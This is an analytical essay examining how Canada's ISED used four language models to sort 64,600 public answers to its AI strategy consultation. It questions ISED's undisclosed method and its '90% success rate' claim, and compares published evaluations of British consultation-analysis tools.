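Two polls give a better idea of what the wider public thinks about regulating AI. The polling firm Leger surveyed 1,518 people online from 22 to 25 August 2025, about five weeks before the consultation opened. According to CFJC Today's *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* (2025), 57% agreed strongly that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, and another 28% agreed less strongly.

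The second poll came just before the strategy's launch. Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,803 adults from 7 to 11 May 2026, weighted by region, gender, age, household income and education. The charts give a total of 1,680, with no explanation for the difference. The survey found that 68% wanted governments to regulate AI and technology companies heavily even if this slowed development, while 16% would leave it to the companies. On the government's own use of AI, 70% preferred caution and 20% preferred active investment.

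The drop from 85% to 68% may reflect the wording of the questions rather than a fall in Canadians' support for regulation over the winter. Leger asked about regulation for a purpose that few people would oppose, while the Angus Reid Institute asked about "heavy" regulation and mentioned a downside.

These polls are also imperfect samples, because members of an online panel volunteer to answer surveys, which is why Leger's poll has no margin of error. But they signed up for surveys in general, and the pollster decides whom to invite, so a strong opinion about AI has much less influence on who takes part. The Angus Reid Institute's charts also include 421 people in Quebec, while ISED could identify only about 240 among more than 11,300 respondents. In Quebec, 61% opposed a large data centre near their homes, compared with 68% nationally, so leaving Quebecers out can change a result.

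ISED's Summary also reports support for regulation, but gives no percentages to compare with these. The contrast is sharper on taxing companies that gain from AI. The Summary leaves this out, but the Angus Reid Institute found that 79% of Canadians agreed that companies should pay more tax if they replace employees with AI. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to attract agreement, so real support may be lower, but the idea is plainly popular.

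## Sorting 64,600 answers with language models

ISED describes its method in a few paragraphs on pages 5 and 16 of the Summary of Inputs. It does not list the steps in order, but its description suggests a likely sequence. Survey software analyzed the answers first. Language models then cleaned them and sorted them into themes, staff reviewed the results, and outside researchers commented on the method. Finally, ISED wrote the Summary, partly by copying text the models had produced.

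An invented answer helps to show where content can get lost along the way. Suppose a nurse replied to the question about where AI adoption has the greatest potential:

> I'm a nurse in Sudbury. AI that writes up my charts would save me an hour a shift and I'd take it tomorrow. Keep it out of triage though, and don't hand patient records to an American company.

### Survey software, translation and cleaning

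ISED began with SimpleSurvey, which BetaKit describes as a Canadian survey tool for organizations. The tool analyzes keywords, topics and sentiment. A keyword count would find "triage" in the nurse's answer but could not show that the nurse wants AI kept out of it. Sentiment analysis scores a text as positive, negative or neutral. If the software gives the whole answer one score, the nurse's enthusiasm and objections may cancel out, and the nurse would seem neutral. ISED does not say whether it scored whole answers or single sentences. It also classified the answers by sentiment later, and it's unclear what SimpleSurvey's scores added.

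Some answers were also translated, as Solomon had told Global News, but ISED left this out of the Summary. Translation can change a text's subject, and ISED's own French edition has an example. The English question on AI literacy refers to awareness of AI's "limitations and biases". In ISED's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), the same question refers to AI's limits and "les préjugés véhiculés à son propos", meaning the prejudices people spread about AI. If the online form used that wording, French and English speakers answered different questions, and ISED grouped their answers together.

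The language models then "cleaned" the answers, which could mean removing duplicates. It could also mean deleting blank entries and fixing spelling, which is fairly harmless, or rewriting a rambling answer as a tidy statement. The nurse's answer might become "AI could reduce paperwork in health care, with safeguards for patient data". That version leaves out triage, and later steps could recover it only by going back to the original text. ISED does not say which version the later steps used.

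### Building the list of themes

ISED has not published its taxonomy or said who wrote it. On page 16 it describes models filing answers into the taxonomy, which suggests that the taxonomy already existed. But on page 5 it says the models read the submissions to "identify common themes", which suggests that the taxonomy came from the answers. Both may be true, since analysts often start with a few broad headings and add more as they read. The eight pillars would have been obvious headings to start with.

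Analysts who choose the themes in advance can work quickly and know what each theme means, but they tend to find what they expected. ISED asked where AI should be adopted but never asked where it shouldn't be. A list based on its questions would probably include a theme for AI in health care but none for uses of AI that people want to rule out, so the nurse's remark about triage wouldn't fit any theme.

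Drawing the themes from the answers can reveal ones nobody expected. The usual method is to have a model read batches of answers and propose themes, then merge the ones that overlap. The result depends on which answers the model reads first and how aggressively the themes are merged. "Ban AI in triage", "no AI in sentencing" and "keep AI out of classrooms" could become one theme about limits on AI, or they could be split among themes about health, justice and education, which would obscure that all three respondents opposed a use of AI.

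ISED's word "intents" is also unclear. ISED says that human review made sure the intents were "meaningful and sensible", and its 90% success figure measures how well the pipeline sorted answers into them. In chatbot software, an intent is what a user wants to get done, such as cancelling an order. ISED may have meant something similar, like a specific request to the government, or it may equally have meant a subtheme. The French edition's literal translation, "intentions précises", doesn't show which. If intents are requests, the nurse's answer contains three: bring in charting tools, keep AI out of triage, and keep records away from American companies. If they are topics, it might contain only two, health care and data.

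### Filing the answers

Once the list of themes is ready, a model receives it along with an answer and a written instruction, called a prompt. Small differences in the prompt matter a great deal. A model told to choose the theme that fits best would probably file the nurse's answer only under AI in health care, which would count the nurse as one more person who wants AI in hospitals. It might add data sovereignty and human judgment if told to list every theme the answer raises.

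Several labels are better than one for an answer like this, but they still may not show which side the respondent is on. A theme called "AI in triage" would include both the nurse's answer and one from a company that sells triage software. Recording whether the respondent is for or against each theme would solve this. ISED says it classified answers by sentiment, which could have served that purpose if it recorded a sentiment for each theme rather than one for the whole answer.

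The pipeline also needs a rule for answers that fit no theme well. It can force each one into the nearest theme, put it under "other" or send it to a person. Many systems reject any label that scores below a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrong labels but leaves more answers unsorted. ISED has not published its rule or the number of answers left without a theme.

ISED also classified the answers by question and pillar, although the online form already recorded which question each person was answering. Perhaps it was looking for answers that addressed a different topic from the question. The nurse's comment about American companies, for example, was written under adoption but belongs under infrastructure or security. If ISED left it there, officials working on data sovereignty would have missed it unless they also searched the adoption answers.

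It is unclear whether the models processed the nearly 300 supplementary papers and letters, which did not follow the form. ISED says it used the same approach for the Task Force reports as for the public's answers, but it does not say this about the papers and letters. Scassa told Karadeglija (2025) in December that it could be a problem if the system did not process some submissions in the same way as others.

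### Why four models?

ISED names Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The last three were their developers' small, cheap models in 2025, and newer models have since superseded all four. Small models are a reasonable choice for sorting thousands of short texts into clear categories. They are more likely to misread sarcasm, or an answer that changes direction halfway, as the nurse's does.

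ISED gives no version number for Haiku or Flash, and each name covers several models. Even with the prompts, an outsider would have to guess which ones to run. ISED also refers to "Canadian models" on page 16 but names only Cohere's, so either the plural is a slip or ISED used a fifth model.

Attard-Frost asks why ISED needed four models instead of one or two. ISED has not said, but there are several plausible reasons.

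The government may have divided the work among the models, for instance by having one propose themes, another sort the answers and a third write summaries. Attard-Frost seems to assume something like this in calling the pipeline a "daisychain". With this approach, losses would accumulate from step to step. If each of four steps kept the full content of 95% of answers, and the losses were independent, only about 81% of answers would remain intact after all four.

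Cost is a related reason to use more than one model, but it hardly explains using four. A cheap model can handle the easy answers and pass the hard ones to a larger model, which takes only two. Sorting 64,600 mostly short answers is also probably not expensive for a ministry, even with a large model.

The models may instead have voted. Suppose each of the four models is right 80% of the time about whether an answer raises data sovereignty, and their mistakes are independent. At least three will be right about 82% of the time, they will split evenly about 15% of the time, and a majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. If staff settled the ties correctly, the system would be right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for each model alone. In practice the gain is smaller, because models trained on similar text make similar mistakes. All four would also be working from the same list of themes.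 If the list has no theme for limits on AI, they will agree and all miss the nurse's point about triage.

ISED could also have had one model check another's labels, or tried four and relied mainly on the best. It may have wanted to include a Canadian model too, since it presents the project as an example of "Canadian-centred AI adoption". How far to trust the results depends heavily on how the models were used. Having all four vote on every answer would guard against one model's mistakes, whereas passing answers through them in sequence could lose information at each step.

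### Reviewers, outside experts and minority opinions

ISED says that people reviewed the work "at several stages" and "validated and refined" the models' analyses. It does not say which stages, how many people took part or how many answers they looked at, and it does not claim that anyone read all 64,600. At 30 seconds per answer, reading them all would take one person about 540 hours, or 14 working weeks, and would take five people about three weeks.

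The kinds of error reviewers look for matter as much as the number of answers they read. A reviewer asked only whether the label "AI in health care" fits the nurse's answer will say yes. To notice the missing label, the reviewer has to ask what else the answer contains. ISED's claim of "comprehensive representation of all perspectives" is therefore hard to accept on the evidence it gives.

ISED also consulted "external Canadian research experts" on the method. It calls their feedback valuable but does not name them or publish their advice. The only suggestion it mentions is to use the Task Force reports when looking for "meaningful minority opinions".

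The aim is good, because a pipeline built to find common themes tends to drop an argument that only five people make, however strong it is. ISED does not explain how the reports helped. The models may have compared the public's answers with the experts' recommendations and kept a rare idea if a Task Force member had also raised it.

If it worked like that, the method favoured minority opinions that someone on the panel shared. An unusual proposal about venture capital had a good chance of a match, because so many members came from business. The nurse's objection to AI in triage would have matched only if a member had written about triage. The method would have missed views that no expert shared, which are the ones a public consultation is best placed to find. ISED's word "meaningful" also leaves open who decided which minority opinions qualified, and by what test.

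### Text that the models wrote

ISED says the pipeline could also produce "high-level, public language summaries", and that the Summary contains parts of its output, "paraphrased or taken directly". In the French edition, ISED more explicitly describes some elements as "repris textuellement", or reproduced word for word. ISED does not mark those passages or say how much of the document they make up. Attard-Frost objects to both omissions and points out that ISED also does not say how reviewers verified the text.

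A model can write a fluent summary without counting anything. Asked to summarize a batch of answers, it may write that respondents "stressed" or "widely supported" something because summaries usually use such phrases. An official can do the same, but readers would have more reason to rely on a sentence if they knew an official had written it from a table of counts than if they knew a model had written it from a sample. Nobody outside ISED can tell which sentences in the Summary were written in which way.

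The nurse might recognize two lines in the published text. ISED reports that respondents highlighted health care as a priority for "responsible integration" and proposed "strong safeguards for sensitive sectors like health care". Both lines are fair, but an official who read them would not learn the most useful part of the answer, that the nurse wanted AI for charting but refused it for triage.

The paragraph disclosing model-written text appears twice in a row in the English edition, with slightly different wording, but only once in the French edition. The mistake is small but awkward, because it is on the page where ISED vouches for its human review.

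### The objection and ISED's reply

Attard-Frost accepts that consultations with thousands of respondents face limits on time and money, and notes that automated analysis of topics and sentiment is common in qualitative research. But Attard-Frost objects that ISED skipped the steps researchers take to make such an analysis trustworthy: disclosing the method, letting others verify it independently and making it possible to trace results back to the data. ISED has not disclosed its prompts, the flow of data between models, or its classification criteria, thresholds and review procedures. Attard-Frost says peer reviewers would scrutinize such a method severely.

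BetaKit had made a similar complaint when ISED released the Summary. In April 2026 BetaKit asked the minister's office for more detail on the classification, but the reply added nothing to what ISED had already published.

ISED's defence of its method therefore has to come from the Summary, which says that the method was months faster than traditional ones, that people validated the results, and that readers can consult the data. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) summarizes the claim about speed as cutting many months to weeks. The published dates fit a more modest claim, since the work was still going on in mid-December, six weeks after the consultation closed, and ISED published the Summary in early February. That is still quick for so much text, but it doesn't show whether the answers were sorted correctly.

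Scassa welcomed the release of the data and credits ISED with disclosing that it used AI. She would be astonished if no other government consultation had already used generative AI without saying so. But she warns that describing a technical system can give results an air of "objectivity and scientific rigor" that may mislead. ISED's disclosure is also scattered. Scassa's post calls the models "unspecified", as they are on page 16, but ISED names them on page 5.

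Still, outsiders can use the data to sort the answers themselves, but not to check ISED's sorting. ISED's record describes the file as input received from the public, which suggests that it contains the answers without the models' labels. BetaKit also built its own keyword lists to count themes, which it probably would not have needed to do if the file had included the labels. Anyone who gets a different result from ISED's cannot tell whether the difference comes from the list of themes, the prompt or a mistake.

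Few consultations meet the standard Attard-Frost is applying to ISED. Officials who summarize submissions by hand rarely publish their coding rules, and nobody can inspect their judgment afterwards. But ISED's instructions to the models are already written down. Publishing them with the list of themes would take little work and would probably reveal nothing about any respondent. ISED has not said why it hasn't published them.

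### The search for a fuller account

ISED does not appear to have published a technical account since February. Its web page on the results lists themes by pillar and links to the report and the dataset, but does not explain the method. Members of ISED's AI Accelerator, a group with relevant experience, helped design and oversee the pipeline. A passage from the federal public service's AI strategy, copied on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, predates any results from the consultation and describes an earlier ISED tool that transcribes and summarizes parliamentary committee meetings.

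The ministry gave no more detail about its method in its next consultation on AI, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (ISED, 2026), which opened in July. It told people that it might use AI tools to process their feedback, depending on how much arrived, but did not say which tools or how it would use them.

The federal AI register could also include an account of ISED's pipeline, but it is unclear whether it does. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as a way to build public trust. According to Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the first version has 409 entries, with details such as each system's developer, capabilities, data sources and expected results. Scassa argues that departments should disclose systematic summarizing with generative AI in administrative processes. She adds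 that using AI to summarize and draft reports can have "very public dimensions" if the work shapes policy documents, which fairly describes what ISED did.

Scassa was still suggesting that the register should record human oversight and performance, so an entry in its first version would not answer Attard-Frost's questions. The second version may go further, because the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises information on quality assurance, success metrics and how departments identify bias. In June 2026 the Treasury Board Secretariat was drafting the second version and expected to publish it by the end of the year. If ISED listed the pipeline there, it would have to explain what it meant by success, but it could still withhold its prompts and list of themes.

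## Checking the models' sorting and the claimed 90% success rate

ISED says that human review ensured "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". This is the only number it gives for how well its models sorted the answers. It does not say what counted as a success, how many answers people checked, how they picked those answers or who judged them. Without those details, readers can't tell whether 90% is an excellent result or a mediocre one.

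"At least" is odd wording for a measurement. A team that checks 500 answers and finds 460 of them right would normally report 92%. The phrase suggests that ISED set 90% as a pass mark and adjusted the pipeline until it passed. That is a sensible way to build such a system, but if staff kept testing on the same few hundred answers, they may have fitted the instructions to those answers, and the rate on the rest would be lower. The usual remedy is to set aside some answers that nobody looks at until the work is finished. ISED also doesn't say whether the 90% describes the models' labels before or after people corrected them.

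### Four ways to score one answer

The invented nurse wanted AI for charting but not for triage, and wanted patient records kept from American companies. Suppose a careful reader files the nurse's answer under three themes, A (AI in health care), B (data sovereignty) and C (limits on AI), and a model files it under only A and B.

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right. Here both are, so precision is 2/2, or 100%. Recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found, which is 2/3, or 67%. The F1 score combines them:

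F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.667 / 1.667 = 0.8

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If the model assigned the nurse all 20 themes on a list, its recall would be perfect but its precision would be only 15%. An ordinary average of the two would be 0.58, but the F1 score would be 0.26. To score a whole consultation, analysts usually calculate F1 for each answer and take the mean.

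ISED could have scored the nurse's answer in other ways. The model failed if every label has to match, but succeeded if one correct label is enough. If each of the 20 themes counts as a separate yes-or-no decision, the model got 19 right, or 95%.

Counting decisions gives the highest success rate, because most themes are absent from most answers. If the average answer raises two of the 20 themes, a program that never assigned any label would still get 90% of its decisions right, but its F1 score would be zero. ISED's wording suggests that it counted answers or labels instead, but nothing it has published rules out counting decisions.

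### What a 10% error rate amounts to

If 90% of the 64,600 answers had the right labels, about 6,460 did not. If ISED instead meant that 90% of individual labels were right, and answers had two labels on average, then about 12,900 labels were wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, about 19% of answers would contain at least one.

The figure also depends on how many answers people checked. Suppose ISED drew 400 at random and found 360 of them correctly sorted. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

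1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.029, or about 3 percentage points

The true success rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 93%, so between about 4,600 and 8,400 answers could have been badly sorted. To support "at least 90%" with the same confidence, reviewers would have had to find about 371 of the 400 correct.

A sample of 400 answers is reasonable for the consultation as a whole but small for any single question. If the sample were spread evenly over the 26 questions, each would have about 15 answers and a margin of error of roughly 15 points. ISED would need 400 answers per question, or 10,400 in total, to reduce the margin to 3 points for every question. At 30 seconds an answer, one person could check that many in 87 hours. These margins apply only to a random sample. If staff checked the answers that looked doubtful, or the first few hundred to arrive, they could infer little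 about the rest.

### Rare themes can fail while the total looks good

One overall rate can also hide where the errors are. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each answer belongs under a single theme. Common themes, such as talent and privacy, hold 92% of the answers, and the pipeline sorts 97% of those correctly. The remaining 8% belong to rare themes, and the pipeline misfiles nine in ten of them. The total is:

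(0.92 × 0.97) + (0.08 × 0.10) = 0.90

ISED could truthfully report a 90% success rate for this pipeline even though it would misplace some 4,650 of about 5,170 answers on rare themes, and so lose most of the unusual things the public said. Those misplaced answers would account for nearly three-quarters of all the errors.

A random check of 400 answers would include only about 32 on rare themes. Reviewers could instead check 50 answers from each theme. That would reveal answers that don't belong there, but not rare points the model missed in answers filed under common themes. ISED says it searched for "meaningful minority opinions", so its success rate on rare themes matters more than its overall rate, but it has published no rates for individual themes.

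### How wrong labels distort the counts

Misfiled answers also change how popular a theme appears. Take a theme that 3% of answers really express. The model finds 90% of those answers (its recall), and it wrongly gives the label to 2% of the answers that don't express the theme (its false-positive rate). The share it reports is:

observed share = (true share × recall) + ((1 − true share) × false-positive rate)

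= (0.03 × 0.90) + (0.97 × 0.02) = 0.046

On a question with 2,500 answers, 75 people (3%) raised the theme, but the model counts 116 (4.6%), about one and a half times the true number. About 48 of those 116 answers never mentioned it. The model still labels 98% of the answers correctly for this theme. Even a small error rate produces many false labels when it applies to the 97% of people who didn't raise the theme.

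With the same error rates, the models would find a theme in 37% of answers when 40% express it. Sorting errors therefore tend to make rare concerns look more common than they are and common ones slightly less common.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the distortion:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

= (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.03

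Epidemiologists correct the results of imperfect medical tests in the same way. The correction requires accurate error rates. If the false-positive rate were 1%, the corrected share would be 4.1%, and if it were 3%, the share would be 1.9%. Checking 400 answers isn't enough to tell those rates apart reliably, so a ministry that wants to report how common a rare concern is has to check many more. It also has to measure precision and recall separately, because the formula can't use a single "success rate".

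### How British officials tested a similar tool

British government teams have published much of what ISED left out. The Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for UK departments, developed one called Consult that works broadly as ISED's pipeline seems to. Consult proposes themes for each question, officials edit the list, and language models then assign the themes to the answers.

Consult's largest published test used Pathways to Work, a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. For 1,000 answers to each question, two people worked independently to show how often reviewers disagreed. One person reviewed each remaining answer. The mean F1 score was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left all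 of Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of answers, while two reviewers chose identical labels on 65%.

In the evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so in their view Consult left out a correct theme about three times as often as it applied a wrong one. They chose "none of the above" for 4.5% of answers, which suggests the list of themes had no large gaps.

The Incubator for AI then checked whether the corrections changed the order of the themes, since officials mostly want to know which concerns came up most. Themes moved half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. This is good evidence that sorting errors didn't change the main findings. But the team left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, because a few labels can move a rare theme many places. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the test doesn't cover the themes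 that sorting errors distort most.

Consult did much worse at sorting replies from a campaign run through another organization's website, where its F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42. The reviewers' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.48. In a second round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI published both rounds' scores and calls the findings encouraging, but doesn't explain the increase. Experts had revised the themes between rounds in the main test, and they may have done so here too.

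An earlier test shows that a tool can score fairly well on average and still misidentify the most common theme. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, including non-surgical ones. The F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers left the labels on 60% of answers unchanged. On one question, Consult assigned the leading theme to 318 answers and the next theme to 277. Reviewers removed the leading theme from 84 of those 318 answers, about a quarter. After all their corrections, the counts were 250 and 329, which put the second theme first.

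The Scottish reviewers also added the label "other" to 14% of answers, often because they saw a point that the list didn't cover. They used the label 793 times, compared with 47 for Consult. The reviewers later thought that Consult's first, longer list had included most of the missing themes and that they should have changed it less. Part of the problem therefore came from people editing the list before the sorting began, which an accuracy figure for sorting alone would not reveal.

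Consult also helped sort evidence for a review of water regulation in England and Wales, which received over 50,000 submissions. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against two groups of reviewers, and 0.74 between the groups. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. The press release also says Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer guide than these percentages, because Consult could match either group while each group could match only the other.

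The review body itself, the Independent Water Commission (2025), was nearly as vague as ISED. It wrote that an evaluation on a sample of answers had found a "high level of alignment" with human analysis, but gave no score. However, it named the tool and published percentages for leading themes along with the number of answers. For example, 19% of 361 answers to one question mentioned nationalisation. Its policy experts also read the long submissions from organizations individually instead of leaving them to the tool.

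### Reviewers who see the model's labels first

In the Pathways to Work and Scottish tests, reviewers saw Consult's labels already ticked on the screen and changed the ones they disagreed with. This saves time, and the median review in the Pathways to Work test took 19 seconds. But people tend to stay close to a first suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring. And if a tired reviewer clicks "save" without reading, the test counts all of the tool's labels as correct.

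The design also affects the comparison between reviewers. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, then one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult's F1 score against each reviewer is 0.8, but the reviewers' score against each other is only 0.67, because each has a label that the other lacks. Consult's labels match each reviewer's more closely than the reviewers' labels match each other because both reviewers started from Consult's. This may explain some of the gap between 0.816 and 0.710. The Pathways to Work test therefore shows that reviewers found fairly little to correct, but it is weaker evidence that the tool sorts as well as people who start without its labels.

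A blind test avoids the problem because people label the answers without seeing the model's work, and analysts compare the results afterwards. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test on a tool the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The tool scored 0.75 in the blind test, which covered about 9,100 answers to 11 questions. It scored 0.93 when researchers saw its labels first, in a test covering 720 answers to seven questions.

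Anchoring probably explains part of that difference, but the tests also used different questions and reviewers. Scores within the blind test ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for a consultation with 26 questions on subjects as different as schools and national defence.

The blind test also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The tool and the human labels agreed on 93% of the yes-or-no decisions about themes, although the F1 score was only 0.75. To allow for easy agreement about absent themes, researchers often use a statistic called kappa:

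kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On ten questions for which the Department for Transport compared people with each other, they agreed on 92% of decisions, but the kappa was only 0.52. These figures imply that chance would have produced agreement of about 83%. The department notes that kappa gives low scores when most themes are absent and is calculated as if people guess when they are unsure, so it reports both numbers.

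How well the tool matches people also depends on who labels the answers. On the eight questions labelled by paid online workers, the tool agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with one another, or slightly better. On one question that the department's own researchers coded blind, the researchers reached a kappa of 0.77 with each other, but the tool reached only 0.60 with them. That comparison covered just 50 answers, so the gap may be partly due to chance. But if ISED's reviewers were policy staff who know the subject, the comparison with the researchers is more relevant.

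The table sets the British results beside the possible meanings of ISED's 90%.

| If "success" means | Reviewers saw the labels first | Reviewers worked blind |
|---|---|---|
| Every label on the answer is right | 60% (Makinson and colleagues); 73% (Incubator for AI) | No figure |
| Average F1 score | 0.76 (Makinson and colleagues); 0.816 (Incubator for AI); 0.93 (Department for Transport) | 0.75 (Department for Transport) |
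| Each yes-or-no decision is right | 98% (Department for Transport) | 93% (Department for Transport) |

If ISED's reviewers found every label right on 90% of answers, its pipeline did far better than Consult, using small models and a method built within months. That is possible, particularly if each answer got only one label or the categories were broad, but the claim would need good evidence. If ISED instead counted yes-or-no decisions about whether each label applied, 90% is slightly worse than the Department for Transport's blind result, and a program that assigned no labels might have matched it.

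None of these sorting scores covers mistakes in the list of themes. In the Department for Transport's sorting test, people had supplied the list. In a separate blind test, the department's tool found only 75% of the themes that people had identified. The department also cites research by its Turing Institute colleagues in which a model sorted answers into themes that a model had generated, while people used their own themes. The best F1 score was 0.45, because gaps in the model's list carried over into the sorting. ISED's 90% is also a rate for sorting answers into existing intents.

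Unlike ISED, the department gives officials a confidence interval with each theme's share. But it calculates the interval by resampling the labelled answers, so the interval accounts for chance in who responded but not for wrong labels. In the earlier example, the theme that was assigned to 4.6% of 2,500 answers would get an interval of roughly 3.8% to 5.5%, which excludes the true figure of 3%. More answers would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the error from wrong labels.

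### Where four models disagree

ISED used four models, so the list of themes and the labels may also have depended on which model did which job. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. The researchers gave versions of Gemini, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral 1,260 public comments on a US rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. Each model had to decide whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and name the comment's main argument in a word or two. The researchers repeated the exercise with five wordings of the instruction.

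On average, each of the four models correctly judged support or opposition for 93% to 96% of the 150 comments the researchers had classified themselves, so by that measure a ministry could choose any of them. But the average number of themes ranged from 137 for Mistral to 237 for GPT-5. Changing the model also affected the themes more than rewording the instruction did. On average, two runs of the same model shared 13% of their combined theme names, compared with only 3% for runs of different models.

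All four models gave the same theme for 1.4% of comments. For 78.3%, they gave three or four different themes, which Najera and colleagues call deep disagreement. This figure overstates how differently the models read the comments, because models that have to invent a two-word label will often choose different words for the same point. In one of the paper's examples of deep disagreement, the labels include "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", which an official would probably merge.

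The researchers then gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same set of comments. Deep disagreement fell to 12.4%, and full agreement rose to 29.9%. But the models now split between two categories on 49% of comments, and on 8.7% they disagreed about whether the commenter supported the rule. The researchers conclude that the experts' list suppressed disagreement without resolving it.

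Even when given a list of themes, the models matched the human choice on only 41% to 70% of the 150 comments, though their accuracy on support or opposition stayed above 90%. Mistral was the best of the four at judging support and opposition under the open instruction, but the worst at choosing themes from the list. A ministry that tested models only on judging support and opposition could therefore have picked the one least suited to sorting arguments.

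Some of the disagreement came from the design of the task. The experts' list had separate categories for nutrition, health, and the relationship between the two. The models could choose only one, even if a comment made several points. Allowing several labels per comment would probably have reduced the disagreement, and clearer boundaries between categories would also have helped.

In the study, one annotator also labelled 40 comments alone, then saw the models' labels and could revise the original ones. The annotator changed 21 labels. In 12 cases the new label matched an idea that a model had proposed, and in nine it was an idea that neither the annotator nor the models had proposed in the first round. So the models' labels influenced the annotator a good deal, though sometimes by prompting a new reading of the comment.

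These results come from a single, fairly technical rule, and 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters. Accuracy was measured against one reading of 150 comments, and the labelling exercise relied on one annotator. The researchers ran the models at their default settings, and newer versions may behave differently. ISED also used smaller models, the answers it received covered many more subjects, and its categories may have been easier to apply. The percentages therefore can't be applied to Canada's consultation, but there was probably a similar gap there between judging a position and sorting an argument.

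If one model generated ISED's list of themes, a different model might have produced a noticeably different list from the same answers, which might have changed the Summary's headings. If all four models generated themes, the list also depended on how someone merged them. ISED could easily have checked how much the choice of model mattered by building the list twice with different models and comparing the two.

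If all four models labelled every answer, ISED could have used their disagreements to direct its reviewers. Disagreement is a better sign of a doubtful label than a model's own confidence, which the Department for Transport had hoped to use. The department's model reported almost total confidence in every decision, including those that reviewers rejected. If ISED's models had disagreed deeply on 12.4% of answers, as in the American study with the experts' list, reviewers would have had about 8,000 answers to read, which would take 67 hours at 30 seconds each. They would still have needed to check a random sample of the rest for mistakes that all four models shared.

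If instead each model did a different job, there were no competing labels to compare. Staff could learn how often the pipeline failed by checking only the final labels, but they would need to check each step to learn where it failed. Readers can't tell from ISED's single figure whether the models did the same job or different ones, or whether the figure applies to one model or to all four together.

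## Reporting what the public said, and counting it again

ISED's Summary of Inputs covers the public's answers in three pages, with a few short paragraphs on each pillar. Respondents wanted a lot of public support for Canadian AI and also feared many of the things AI might do.

| Pillar | What respondents asked for | What they feared or warned against |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | A national talent strategy, with better pay, scholarships and easier immigration; labs to test AI against ethical standards | Short-term hype; neglect of the environment, workers and Canadian data |
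| AI adoption | Real uses instead of pilot projects; tax incentives; safeguards in health care | Premature deployment; overhyped generative AI; environmental harm; privacy risks; job losses |
| Commercialization | Grants, tax credits and government contracts; Canadian ownership of intellectual property and data | Foreign dominance; AI bubbles; environmental impacts; exploitation of creative industries |
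| Champions and investment | A sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm; mentorship; government procurement | An AI bubble; chasing global dominance at the expense of education and social safety nets |
| Safe AI and public trust | Risk-based certification; independent audits; disclosure of AI use; penalties for breaking the rules | Bias; privacy breaches; job losses; the environmental footprint of data centres |
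| Education and skills | AI in school curricula; short credentials; lifelong learning; critical thinking | Job losses; environmental harm; dependence on AI for thinking |
| Infrastructure | Canadian-controlled computing power; better rural connections; public–private partnerships | Reliance on foreign providers; data centres' use of energy and water |
| Security | AI security centres; staged attacks to test defences; strict liability laws; human control | Misuse in sensitive sectors; misinformation; foreign interference |

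Environmental concerns come up under every pillar except security, although none of the 26 questions asked about the natural environment. Respondents must have raised the subject unprompted, but the same small group may have raised it under several pillars.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or music, drew some of the strongest language. Under the pillar on trust, ISED reports demands for strict regulation of generative AI, and under adoption ISED lists it as an example of overhyped technology.

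The call for strict liability is the most specific legal demand in these pages. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm its AI caused even if nobody could show that the company had been careless. ISED does not say whether respondents wanted this for all AI or only for AI used in areas such as critical infrastructure, or whether developers or users would have to pay.

ISED reports complaints that AI companies use creative works without permission or payment. Respondents wanted stronger intellectual property laws, fair compensation, and "opt-in consent", meaning that developers would have to ask first. ISED reports no opposing view. Yet Khan (2025), in *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies*, found sharply divided views among industry stakeholders in the ministry's report on an earlier consultation about copyright and generative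 AI. It would be surprising if nobody on the other side of that dispute had responded to the AI strategy consultation.

ISED's Summary also has no heading for uses of AI that respondents wanted to rule out. *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*, a Government of Canada report on a narrower consultation, has a section on areas where people thought the government should not use AI. A similar section in ISED's Summary could have included the invented nurse's view that AI should be kept out of triage.

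### The supplementary papers

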